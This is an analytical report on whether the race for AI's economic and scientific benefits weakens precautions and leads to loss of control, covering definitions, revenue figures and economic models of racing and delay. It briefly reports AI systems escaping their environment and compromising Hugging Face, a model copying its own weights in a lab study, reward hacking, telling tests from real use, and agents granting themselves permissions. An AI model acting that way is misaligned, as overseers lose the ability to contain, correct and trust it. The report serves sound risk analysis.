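# Does the pursuit of AI's economic and scientific benefits lead to loss of control?

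## What is the argument, and which links does it depend on?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies sell systems that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Each product is built on a general-purpose model, which a company trains on very large amounts of data and then adapts to many uses. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models, known as frontier models. Investors hope these models will bring profit, scientists hope for faster discovery, and governments hope for an advantage over other countries.

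Many researchers argue that the drive to capture these benefits wears away the precautions that keep AI systems under human control. Some senior people inside the companies agree, and several of their statements from September 2026 appear in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment (making a system pursue the ends its makers intend) or monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was less impressed by the industry's warnings, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Sincere or not, such statements are opinions. The argument has to stand on its steps, of which there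 are four:

1. The benefits of advanced AI are large, and most of them go to those who move early.
2. This creates pressure to spend less time, money and computing power on precautions.
3. Thinner precautions make control failures more likely.
4. With capable enough systems, a control failure can become an irreversible loss of control.

Each link needs its own evidence, because support for one does not carry over to the rest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this requirement to any account of catastrophe. For illustration, if each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, chance of holding. The chain concerns only whether the pursuit of benefits is a cause of losing control, so a weak chain would not make AI safe. A public laboratory with no time pressure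 and no interest in profit could also misjudge its system and lose control of it.

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) played with the fear of losing control to machines, and the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener later raised it seriously. The part of the argument about haste came much later. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically modelled teams that can trade safety for speed. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) treated racing as a problem for political scientists. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, applied the idea to companies. It described safety as a collective action problem, in which every company might prefer that all of them take care, but each might still take too little.

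### What counts as losing control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with contributions from over 100 experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". No such situation has occurred. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording describes much the same state but allows for differences of degree, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole emergency plan on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The distinction also matters for the fourth link, because a loss of control that people recovered from would not be irreversible, even if the recovery took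 years and ruined an industry.

Others define loss of control more loosely. The definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) mentions the loosest reading, under which a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails counts as loss of control. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical incidents that developers must report, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common and usable definition, both in writing on AI and in other safety-critical industries, and found none.

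If loss of control were defined loosely, the argument would be true almost at once, because small incidents have already occurred. This report calls these incidents control failures, meaning limited events in which an AI system acts outside what people authorised it to do and people then contain it. In a serious control failure in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that plan and use tools to pursue a goal) escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

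Misuse differs from a control failure because the harm comes from a human's intention. When a criminal tells a system to write malware and it does, the system may be working exactly as its designers built it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by cause in this way. An ordinary accident, such as a medical chatbot giving the wrong dose because it is unreliable, involves neither bad intent nor a breach of authority. If a company asks an agent to tidy a database and the agent grants itself new permissions in order to finish, that is a control failure even if the database ends up tidy, because the agent went past its limits without being told to. The categories can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control.

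Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, where people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer exercise control. The passive kind falls outside the chain because it doesn't require a control failure. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), enough disruption by AI would also cause humans to lose control, even if no machine took charge.

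### The size of the prize, and who gets it

The money is certainly large. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, a total that includes spending on things other than AI. Revenue is far smaller but growing fast. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI about $10 billion, the latter nearly three times its figure of a year before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). (The OpenAI number comes from an unnamed source, and the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.)

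PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports operating losses for the quarter of $10.9 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic. OpenAI was nonetheless raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times the annualized revenue of about $50 billion reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Most of the expected economic gain has therefore yet to arrive, and it may fall short. OpenAI's annualized revenue had been flat for two months, and in a November survey cited in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big builders of data centres to announce a spending cut within six months.

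The claim that early movers take most of the benefit has weaker support than the claim about the benefit's size. Anthropic overtook OpenAI by some measures in 2026, and OpenAI then regained momentum with new models and steep price cuts. When the lead changes within a year and prices fall, moving first does not seem to bring a permanent reward. Followers can also catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The link would be supported if the leading company earned lasting profits and kept its customers after a rival caught up, but it would fail if rivals could imitate the leader quickly and at low cost.

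Even if early adoption brings no lasting advantage in the market, this link in the argument can still hold if companies believe that it does. Bengio and colleagues list the expectation of a lasting advantage from early adoption among the factors that shape decisions to deploy AI, and an executive who holds that expectation will hurry whether or not it is true.

### Where the time can go, and what presses on it

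Bengio and colleagues divide the development of a model into six overlapping stages, which help show what a hurried developer could cut. Staff first collect and clean the data, and may filter out dangerous material such as knowledge useful for biological weapons. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process that data for weeks or months while the model learns general patterns. In post-training, developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, typically alternating with tests until the results meet their specification. They then build the model into a product, adding filters and tools. Next they deploy it, either to customers or to their own staff. Use inside the company is called internal deployment, and outsiders know little about it. After release, developers monitor how the system behaves and repair its faults.

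A company can save time or computing power at nearly every stage of building and running an AI system. It can give testers two weeks instead of the six they asked for, or end post-training at the first acceptable result. It can use chips that would run a monitoring system to serve paying customers instead. It can also let an agent take risky steps without waiting for a human's approval, which makes the agent faster and so more useful.

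Three pressures could push a developer to make such cuts. The first is the benefits themselves, which would tempt even a company with no rivals. Further testing delays the revenue or the new medicine, while much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. Bengio and colleagues treat the fact that others would bear much of the harm as a market failure, and Grey and Segerie list corporate indifference to known risks separately from racing. The second pressure is competition, because a developer that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival. The third is racing, which arises if a large part of the reward depends on arriving first or staying ahead.

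States may also race one another. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that if countries strive to be first to build AI that matches the most competent humans at most mental work, they risk a race to the bottom in both safety practices and the rules that govern them. Axios reported that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued for speed by saying "We can't pause", because the Chinese won't. Rendall and colleagues doubt this premise because they think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Here too, though, a country may race because it believes its rival will, even if that belief is wrong.

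These pressures need different remedies. If all the American developers merged, competition between them would end, but the temptation of the benefits and the rivalry with China would remain.

It is easy to accept that developers face this pressure. The best evidence of whether they yield to it would be their own records, which might show that a company shortened a test period after a rival announced a release, or that a safety team's share of the chips fell as sales rose. If a company repeatedly held back a profitable model while its rivals released theirs, that would be strong evidence against the second link. OpenAI did pause parts of its frontier development after the break-in at Hugging Face, but a pause after an accident is weaker evidence of restraint than a pause before one.

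### From thinner precautions to a failure

The argument depends on the safety margin, the gap between the precautions in place and the minimum that would prevent a failure. More capable systems raise that minimum, so a developer can spend more on safety every year while its margin shrinks. A company that starts with an ample margin can also drop a test and still have enough precautions to prevent a failure. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control does not by itself prove that control is inadequate.

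The precautions may not work very well in the first place. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, and at reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. If a test would miss the danger anyway, running it for six weeks instead of two would help little. Failures would then come more from ignorance than from haste, and a developer with no commercial motive would have them too. The third link therefore requires precautions that catch real problems and that improve with more time and money.

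The cleanest test would be to hold the model fixed, vary the precautions and count the failures. Investigators of a real incident can approximate this by asking whether a check the developer skipped would have caught the problem. Such evidence is scarce so far. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well risk management works in practice, partly because of a lack of incident reports.

### From a failure to a loss of control

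Most control failures end when somebody notices and shuts the system down. According to Bengio and colleagues, a failure would grow into a loss of control only if three conditions held together: the system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and it runs in a place that gives it the access and permissions to do harm. The usual explanation for the propensity is misalignment, which means that a system pursues ends its developers or users did not intend. Commercial pressure most directly affects the third condition, since broad access and few restrictions also make an agent useful to a customer.

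In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. In one laboratory study, a model took what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and copied them to new servers. Outside such settings, models could not yet reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power. Capabilities have grown since then, so the judgement may no longer hold. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has suggested that AI agents past that level might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

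Evidence for or against the fourth link has to come from its parts, because nobody can confirm the link by waiting for the outcome. Tests can show whether agents keep running when their operators try to stop them, and drills can show how long operators take to regain control. The link would look weaker if people kept recovering quickly from failures of increasingly capable systems, and much stronger if a failure took months to contain and required help from outside the company. Even then, anyone arguing that the loss would be irreversible has to explain why later attempts at recovery would fail too.

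### The main objections

Companies may profit from keeping AI under control, because customers have little use for a system that ignores its limits and malfunctions put off new buyers. Rivals may restrain one another through agreements or rules that bind them all. The benefits may also arrive too slowly to justify a race. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Some experts think that AI systems will never acquire the capabilities the fourth link requires, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Restraint could itself be dangerous if careful developers slow down and a reckless company or hostile state takes the lead.

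## Would a developer without rivals still accept too much risk?

If only one company in the world could build frontier models, it could test each model for as long as it liked, because no rival would take its customers in the meantime. The benefits would still tempt it to hurry, but perhaps not enough to make it take too much risk.

Economists and philosophers have studied a similar case with models in which a single decision-maker chooses for everyone how fast to go. Several of these models concern human extinction, which keeps the arithmetic manageable. Extinction is only the worst form of loss of control, though, because people could lose control of AI and survive.

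### The scientific promise

In a speech to the United Nations in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted "profound progress in the near future" against ancient diseases (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Two weeks later, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, announced "a new era of discovery" (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*, 2026). Someone who sincerely holds such hopes would want to hurry even if they had no interest in money.

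The best evidence for AI's benefits comes from mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten proofs by Astra, a model it had not yet released. Each settled a problem that had been open for at least ten years, and Quartz (2026) reported that software had verified every step. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) points out that progress in mathematics could also speed up work in medicine and engineering.

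On 6 October OpenAI followed with a much larger release of 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from the unnamed model behind its contested claim to have solved the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Such a check shows that the logic holds, but not that the result is new or important. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*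 adds that mathematicians had yet to confirm the most famous claims, and that the advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. Even if reviewers reject many of the manuscripts, the rest would be a remarkable amount of mathematics for so little computing.

On 23 September Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system has an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a repeating DNA pattern that somewhat resembles the gene-editing system CRISPR. About 950 agents had searched for 21 hours, and Anthropic said the same analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist in Copenhagen, replied that his group had been studying the system for four years. The group had shared its key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers, and he worried that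 Anthropic had trained later models on those findings. Anthropic told The Irish Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's work.

Whoever deserves the credit, the finding is far from a treatment. Anthropic's researchers had not worked out what the viral sequences do. Outside scientists quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* said the results were interesting but preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing.

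### What a delay would cost

About 170,000 people die every day, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would mean about 62 million more deaths. Delays in gaining knowledge also do harm, because a proof or a drug is no use to people who needed it ten years earlier. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide on a dangerous operation, when refusing it is also dangerous.

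The figure of 62 million is an upper limit, and the true number is probably much lower. Bostrom himself expects medical advances from AI just short of that level to reduce deaths slowly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world. Scientists could also keep using existing models if the next frontier model were delayed. By waiting, we would therefore lose only the extra benefit of the more capable system, which nobody has measured.

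### How much danger is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, set out the trade-off between growth and extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, society uses AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year of use carries a risk d of extinction. (Strictly, T measures how intensively society uses AI, and all the growth and danger arrive at once.) The chance of survival is exp(−dT), so society chooses the T that maximises

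exp(−dT) × (u + gT)

where u is the value of life at today's consumption and gT is what growth adds to it. This version assumes logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Setting the derivative to zero gives

T = 1/d − u/g

Jones sets u at 6 because a typical estimate of the value of a year of life in the United States is about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption per person. He assumes growth of 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, and an extinction risk of 1% a year. T is then 100 − 60, or 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is 1 − exp(−0.4), about one in three. A society with these preferences would knowingly accept that risk in exchange for the higher consumption.

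At a risk of 2% a year, the formula gives minus ten years, which means society should never start using AI. Doubling the risk therefore changes the best policy from forty years of use to none. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, and the true risk is unknown.

The answer also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility, though much of the literature favours higher values. At 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling however rich people become. In either case, society should use AI until a year of life is worth g/d years of consumption, which is ten in this example. A year of life is worth six years of consumption today, and its worth rises as people grow richer. With logarithmic utility, it reaches ten only after the 55-fold rise in consumption. With risk aversion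 of 2, it reaches ten after a rise of 57%, which takes about 4.5 years and carries a total risk of about 4%.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model adds medical progress. Society now decides whether to adopt AI at all, and adoption carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting under different assumptions about AI's benefits.

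| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the model, the accepted risk is the one that would exactly cancel the expected gain in wellbeing. With risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because wellbeing is already close to its ceiling. The wellbeing gained from extra years of life has no such ceiling. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so a person can weigh a smaller chance of death from cancer directly against a larger chance of death from AI. Faster growth alone raises expected wellbeing by about 5%, but faster growth with a halved death rate raises it by about 41%.

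Giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, since extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

That last figure is a poor guide to policy. It assumes a choice between AI now and no AI ever, so refusing the gamble means shorter lives for every later generation. If society could wait fifty years and get the same medicine at a much lower risk, giving weight to future generations would favour waiting. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety work can still reduce the danger. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) examines pauses within Jones's framework and, after correcting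 an error in the code, finds that some are optimal. Jones's planner also treats a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the risk of extinction worse, and Jones notes that this view could lead to lower limits.

### Waiting while people die

Bostrom begins with the same stark choice. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would drop to about 33%.

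He then allows society to wait while safety research lowers the risk. People go on dying in the meantime, so there comes a point at which another year of waiting costs more life than it saves. Rearranging his formula, society should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate (2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.07%) and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, society should launch at a risk of about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, that takes 9.4 years. If safety work halves the risk every year, the launch point is about 3.4%, and society gets there from 50% in less than four years. Fast progress makes waiting worthwhile but also gets the job done sooner.

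Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours developing that system quickly and then being ready to pause for months or a few years before full deployment. The developer would have to be willing to stop just when the product was ready.

The results are less robust than the 97% suggests. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, launching immediately is best in the basic model. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, never launching is best, unless life afterwards would also be much better. The analysis also counts only people who are alive now, as Bostrom says in his subtitle. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that other important factors would bear on the best timing overall. He cites his earlier work, which showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile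 for future generations if it reduced the risk of extinction. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He also objects on behalf of people alive now, since he is 58 and doubts that he will reach 65 if the race continues.

### Is standing still safe?

Jones's models include no extinction risk other than AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that once any dangerous technology exists, stopping may be riskier than going on. Their argument depends on the distinction between state risk and step risk. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in some condition, like the yearly chance of nuclear war while countries have nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from making a change, such as switching on the first superintelligence. According to Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*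 (2021), the term "step risk" is Bostrom's, and the philosopher Toby Ord calls it transition risk.

Growth can reduce state risk by shortening the dangerous period. A hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a century but only about 5% over fifty years. Richer societies are also willing to spend more on safety, so danger may rise as technology advances and then fall as wealth grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. They judge growth by the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, which is what matters most to anyone concerned about distant generations. People with that concern can therefore have reason to favour faster growth, even if it doesn't promise longer lives.

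With step risk, by contrast, carrying out the same dangerous experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged unless a faster pace raises the hazard more than proportionally, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). If doubling the pace quadruples the hazard, for example, the dangerous period is half as long but the total risk doubles. Weaker precautions could have this effect.

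Their reassurance applies only partly to AI. The 2024 version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, considers an acceleration that affects all sectors equally. A company that speeds up frontier AI doesn't speed up vaccines, or methods of checking AI systems, by the same amount. The argument also depends on policy to turn wealth into safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner make an exception for cases where policy fails badly enough.

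### Waiting in order to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion that does not depend on extinction. In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may cause serious harm, and society learns over time how large the danger is. According to Jones's summary, the main result is that adoption may have to wait if the harm is partly irreversible. For example, a hospital would lose little by trying a new system early if it could quickly return to its old methods, but if it could not, it would give up the chance to decide with better information.

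In their model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later. The best pace can even be slower for a technology that promises faster growth, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes their tentative remedy as a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors. This case for delay doesn't depend on special concern for future generations, because people who cared only about their own lifetimes would also want to learn more before committing.

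Most of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes about waiting. In Jones's second model, a society that refuses AI loses its benefits permanently. Bostrom allows for safety to improve during a delay but counts the deaths that occur in the meantime. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting is valuable because it provides information, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that waiting is also dangerous. A person could accept the mathematics of all four models and still favour either speed or delay, depending on how quickly safety research was progressing and how much of the harm could be reversed.

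### When a company makes the choice

A company doesn't weigh everybody's gains and losses as these imagined planners do. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms adopt a technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it causes. Jones's formula shows roughly how much this could matter, even for a company with no competitors. If the true risk of extinction were 2% a year, society would never start running the system. But a company that counted only half the harm would act as if the risk were 1%. With logarithmic utility, it would run the system for 40 years and expose everyone to a 55% chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, it would run it for 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction would be about 9%.

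A good reply is that extinction would kill the executives too. In Jones's first model, population size cancels out because each person shares equally in the growth and the danger, so a selfish but typical person would choose the same T as society. Rich people should be even more cautious, since extra consumption does less for them. A sole developer also expects years of profits that a catastrophe would destroy, and no rival can take those profits while the developer runs more tests.

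The reply is weaker if a loss of control would ruin other people but leave the company's owners alive. It is also weaker if the owners want longer life, fame or influence, because the ceiling on consumption doesn't apply to these. Binder found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more risk. One reason is that an individual's chance of dying in a given year is usually far higher than humanity's chance of dying out, so the individual loses more by waiting a year.

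A developer acting alone would also rely on its own estimate of the danger. In Jones's example, an honest company that believed the risk was 1% would continue for decades, even though the true risk was 2%, high enough that it should stop. People who thought the risk was high would be less likely to found such a company or stay in it, so its leaders would tend to be optimists even if nobody deliberately understated the risk. A sole developer would therefore probably accept more risk than a well-informed society would, though no one has measured how much more.

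Even a perfectly informed company would have no obvious right to decide when to release superintelligence. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have reason to want it sooner, while the young and comfortable have reason to wait. A society can debate that conflict and settle it by law, but a company would settle it for everyone, including people who had never bought anything from it, by choosing a release date.

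## How does competition change the safety a developer chooses?

Even a developer with no rivals would probably accept too much risk, and competition adds a further reason to hurry. Several economists and philosophers have built precise models of how far competition could lower safety, and under what conditions.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

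A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can respond in two ways:

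- It can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − D. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − D.
- It can stand back. The leader then wins and succeeds with probability s, so the other team's expected payoff is s(1 − e).

The rival does better by overtaking when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and describe the process of reaching this level as a ratchet, in which each team slightly reduces its precautions in response to the other.

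With a lead of D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader can choose safety of at most 0.2 without giving its rival a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e = 0.4, the limit rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. When the leader chooses 0.5, the rival would get 0.3 from overtaking (0.5 − 0.2) and 0.3 from standing back (0.5 × 0.6), so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose safety of 0.6 instead, the rival would get almost 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.36 from standing back.

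In the example with e = 0.4, racing halves both teams' expected payoffs. The leader's is 0.5 and the rival's is 0.3. If both had kept to complete safety, the leader would still have won, and the payoffs would have been 1 and 0.6, but neither team can bring about that outcome alone. An agreement is harder to reach with e = 1, because the losing team would get nothing even if both teams were careful.

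### What rivals know about each other

In this model, the leading team cuts its precautions because it can see that its rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows any capabilities, even its own.

In the last case, all n teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. The cut also makes disaster slightly more likely, but only in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

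The table puts numbers into the formulas for all three cases.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, two teams that don't know the gap between them choose complete safety, because the gap is probably wide and a small cut in precautions would probably not change who wins. Once they learn the true gap, a leader who is ahead by less than 1 has to cut its precautions to stay in front. A leader who is further ahead had already chosen complete safety and can't become any safer, so learning the gap only adds danger.

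In this model, the teams are always safest when they know nobody's strength, including their own, but knowing everybody's isn't always the most dangerous. In the last row, losing matters less to the teams, so the leader can choose more safety for each unit of lead it sees. The teams are therefore safer when they know each other's strength than when each knows only its own.

In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace the danger of public knowledge to the original model's extreme assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Real research depends partly on luck. When Emery and colleagues let the weaker team win some of the time, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads still decided most races. Otherwise it was often safer, because teams that discovered a wide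 gap between them competed less hard.

It is unclear which case describes AI companies. They publish test scores when they release a model, so everyone can see whose released models are ahead. They know less about each other's unreleased models, such as the one behind OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts.

### Why more rivals make it worse

The formula μ/(en) also shows why the number of teams matters. A team's own carelessness harms it only when it wins, which happens less often with more teams, while the advantage it gains from taking less care stays the same. In the table's first column, the disaster rate rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need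 to take risks.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people.) In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together put more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

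They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though the expected value of success is negative. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

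Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. Winning the race then has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, so each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one rival is going to build it regardless, a firm can expect −80 if it stays out and −50 if it enters with an even chance of winning, so it enters.

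This reasoning assumes that one more competitor adds little to the danger. If the firm's entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 55%, entering would be worth −87.5, and the firm would do better to stay out. An executive who says that the race will happen anyway is therefore making a factual claim about how much their own company adds to the risk, and the case for entering depends on whether that claim is true.

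UChicago News reports that the result may explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology. It may also explain why they ask for regulation. A company can selfishly want a rule that binds everyone, because the rule would relieve the pressure on it to keep up.

In the same model, giving each firm more resources, such as chips, always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because a firm that expects to gain from success has reason to spend some of them on safety. Restricting the supply of chips, a popular remedy, could then increase the risk. Nobody knows whether today's industry is above or below the critical number.

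### How much faster do rivals go?

These models show the direction of the effect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate its size. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Safety knowledge builds up each month and lowers the danger at every later stage, so a slower developer reaches each new level of capability better prepared. But it also spends longer at each level, which adds back some danger. A catastrophic failure or loss of control at any one developer wipes out the value of all three.

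Gan compares a race between developers to a common rule that sets the same research share for all of them. The rule maximises the developers' joint payoff, so it is roughly what they would choose if they merged. It gives no weight to consumers or to anyone else a catastrophe would harm.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
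| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan took the inputs in the first row, 18 months and 75%, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the calibration illustrative. The other rows show what the model implies if those inputs are right.

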